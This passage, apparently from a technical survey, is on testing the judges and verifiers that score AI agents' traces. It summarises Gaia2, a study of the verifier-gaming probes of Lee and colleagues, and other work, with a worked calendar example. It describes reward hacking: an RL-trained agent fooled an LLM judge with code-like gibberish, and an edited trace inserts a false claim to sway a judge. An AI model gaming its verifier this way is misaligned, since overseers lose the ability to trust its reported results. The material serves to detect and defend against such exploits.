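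Some score changes can't be classed as failures. If two reviewers disagree about whether an edit made the agent's work worse, a small drop in score may be reasonable. It is safest to base the main result only on the edits reviewers agreed about, and to report how many they disagreed about.

### Changing actions that are known to be right

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test an agent's judge before using it. In this benchmark from Meta, agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. Each task comes with a minimal set of correct write actions, which are those that change something, such as sending a message. Agents can read without limit.

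The verifier matches the agent's write actions to the correct ones. A program compares values that must match exactly, such as an email's ID, and a language model checks whether flexible text, such as the email's body, is equivalent. A dependency graph records which actions must come before others, so independent actions can happen in any order.

To test this verifier, Froger and colleagues changed the correct actions in ways that should either keep the solution valid or break it, then checked whether the verifier's verdicts matched. They point out that such tests catch only the failures the tester anticipated, and that the edited traces may not resemble anything an agent would do.

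They therefore also labelled 450 traces from real agents by hand. The verifier matched 98% of the labels, and 99% of the traces it accepted were correct. A language model given all the actions and criteria at once matched 72%, and only 53% of the traces it accepted were correct. These traces came from agents running the benchmark, so they don't show how the verifier would perform against an agent trained to satisfy it.

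### One calendar task, edited and checked

The same approach works for a judge that scores every step. Suppose a user asks an agent to move Tuesday's meeting with Ana to the first free hour on Wednesday afternoon and email her the new time. This invented trace is correct.

| Step | Type | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | Find Tuesday's meeting with Ana | Event 41, at 3 pm |
| 2 | Read | Look up Ana's email address | One match |
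| 3 | Read | List Wednesday afternoon's events | Busy from noon to 2 pm |
| 4 | Write | Move event 41 to Wednesday at 2 pm | Event moved |
| 5 | Write | Email Ana the new time | Email sent |

A tester could edit it in the following ways.

| Edit | Change to the trace | Is the edited trace still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Repeat step 3 straight away | Yes, the second call changes nothing |
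| Faulty padding | Repeat step 5 | No, Ana gets two emails |
| Reordering | Swap steps 1 and 2 | Yes, neither uses the other's result |
| Faulty reordering | Put step 4 before step 3 | The meeting ends up in the right place, but the agent chose the time before checking the calendar |
| Correctness-flipping | Move the meeting to 1 pm and email Ana that time | No, the user is double-booked |
| Attempted exploit | As above, plus "The calendar confirms that 1 pm is free" | No, and step 3 contradicts the added sentence |

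To validate the edits, the tester can:

1. Restore a saved copy of the environment, rerun the edited calls and replace the old results with the new ones.
2. Compare the final state and the full list of write actions with those of the original. The list matters because an agent might make a harmful change and then reverse it.
3. Record which earlier results each call relies on, and reject any order that puts the call before them.
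4. Ask two people who haven't seen the judge's scores to review a random sample of each edit.

The third check is needed to catch errors like the faulty reordering, which would pass the first two checks because it leaves the final state, the write actions and their order unchanged. A graph that covers only write actions, like the one in *Gaia2*, would also miss the reordering.

A tester who has no copy of the environment to rerun has to be more cautious. *SynthAgent* (2025), which cleans up web agents' traces for use as training data, swaps two steps only when they don't affect each other, such as opening a filter and setting the sort order.

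Tests that reword the request also need to avoid changing the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) paraphrases robots' instructions to test reward models that judge the robots from images. It excludes paraphrases that change the required action, such as "drop the apple" for "place the apple", because the same movement could then deserve a different reward.

Each harmless edit should be paired with one that changes the meaning, since a judge that ignored the request would give the same verdicts however it was reworded. *MetaAct* (2026) tested both kinds of edit on small programs that block an agent's bad actions. Four kinds of harmless rewording changed no decisions, while changing the goal's meaning added 22 blocks to the original 63. Some of the programs never read the goal, so rewording it could not have changed their decisions.

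*BabelJudge* (2026) offers nine ready-made edits to agents' traces, including repeated steps, calls to tools that don't exist, meaningless arguments and stopping halfway. In its tests, a judge picks the better of two whole traces, so a tester would have to adapt it for judges that score individual steps.

### An agent that confused its judge with code

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of their verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, they found an exploit that none of these edits would have revealed. It appeared in search tasks, where the only write action is the final message to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In a published example, the user asks which contact appears in the most calendar events, and the agent replies with nested template commands that name nobody. The language model that compared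 messages accepted this reply.

The exact checks couldn't catch the exploit because the agent had called the right tool the right number of times. The weakness was in the only part of the verifier that read free text. Froger and colleagues added a second question for the language model, about the message's style rather than the task, and report that this stopped the exploit in later runs. They don't say how often the exploit had succeeded or how long those runs lasted, so another closed-loop test would be sensible before relying on the fix.

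### Measuring how hard an agent pushes on its judge

A training run without reward hacking is reassuring only if the judge's score had some influence on the agent. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, propose a way to measure that influence. Their agent designs machine-learning systems by choosing the input features, the type of model and its settings. It also gives reasons, such as "income is an important feature". The verifier tests each reason by reversing it, for instance by removing income and retraining, and seeing how far accuracy falls. In its basic form, the score is

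RCS = (1/k) Σ max(0, Q − Q_i)

where k is the number of claims, Q is the system's accuracy and Q_i is its accuracy with claim i reversed.

This metric scores claims instead of steps and isn't a learned PRM, but as with averaged step scores, leaving out low-scoring items raises the result. If two of eight claims each score 0.04 and the other six score 0, the average is 0.01. Stating only those two claims raises it to 0.04 without improving the system.

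The search maximises Q + λ × RCS, where λ is the verifier's weight. The pressure ratio is

ρ = average of (λ × RCS) / standard deviation of Q

over the designs tried in a run. If ρ is far below 1, differences in accuracy decide nearly everything. In the agent's usual configuration, average ρ was between 0.007 and 0.089 on the six tasks, so its earlier good behaviour had shown little about the verifier's robustness.

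Lee and colleagues then ran four probes, using one language model (Solar Pro 3), six tasks and three random seeds.

| Probe | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Raised the verifier's weight, taking ρ as high as 64 | No significant fall in the number of claims |
| Access | Let the agent test up to four feature removals before submitting each design | Fewer claims and a higher pass rate on four tasks |
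| Reliability | Counted how often the verifier returned no usable signal | 0% to 9.3% of the time |
| Capability | Explained the scoring rule and told the agent to make fewer claims | 18% to 35% fewer claims on four tasks |

The capability probe shows that the agent could shorten its list of claims, so inability does not explain the result of the pressure probe. Lee and colleagues attribute that result largely to their set-up, in which the feedback never mentioned the number of claims and each run was short, so the agent had little chance to discover the trick.

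The access probe produced the most worrying result. On a credit-scoring task, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50% when the agent could query the verifier first. But the RCS, which measures how well the stated reasons hold up, fell by more than half on data kept out of the search.

| Task | Held-out RCS without access | With access | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 0.034 | 0.016 | A scoring cap affected all three final designs with access |
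| Madelon (synthetic data) | 0.188 | 0.095 | The cap affected two of three, and results varied widely |
| Product descriptions | 0.069 | 0.024 | Results varied widely, and the pass rate fell too |

On the other three tasks, the score hardly changed. The cap limits the accuracy drop credited to any one test to 0.02 when a design uses ten features or fewer. On the first two tasks, the cap applied to none of the final designs without access, so it could have created part of the gap. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and call their evidence preliminary. Comparing the accuracy drops before the cap is applied would show how much of the gap is real.

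They also ran one configuration twice to measure chance variation. The second run's score was between 0.61 and 2.71 times the first's, depending on the task, and they note that the ratios for all three falls in the table are below 0.61. But the order of the runs is arbitrary, and reversing it turns 2.71 into 0.37, which puts the credit-scoring and Madelon falls inside the range. On the three tasks in the table, the two runs differed by at most 13%, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the falls, but a single repeat is weak evidence for either conclusion.

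The pressure ratio, ρ, would be useful for closed-loop tests of PRMs if it used the spread of the PRM's weighted scores instead of the verifier's average score. With the average, a verifier that gave every design the same high score would have a high ρ without affecting any choice. Lee and colleagues partly address this by also counting how often the verifier changed which design won. The winner changed in 5 of 18 runs in the usual configuration, always between designs with equal accuracy, and in 14 of 18 with a weight of 5.
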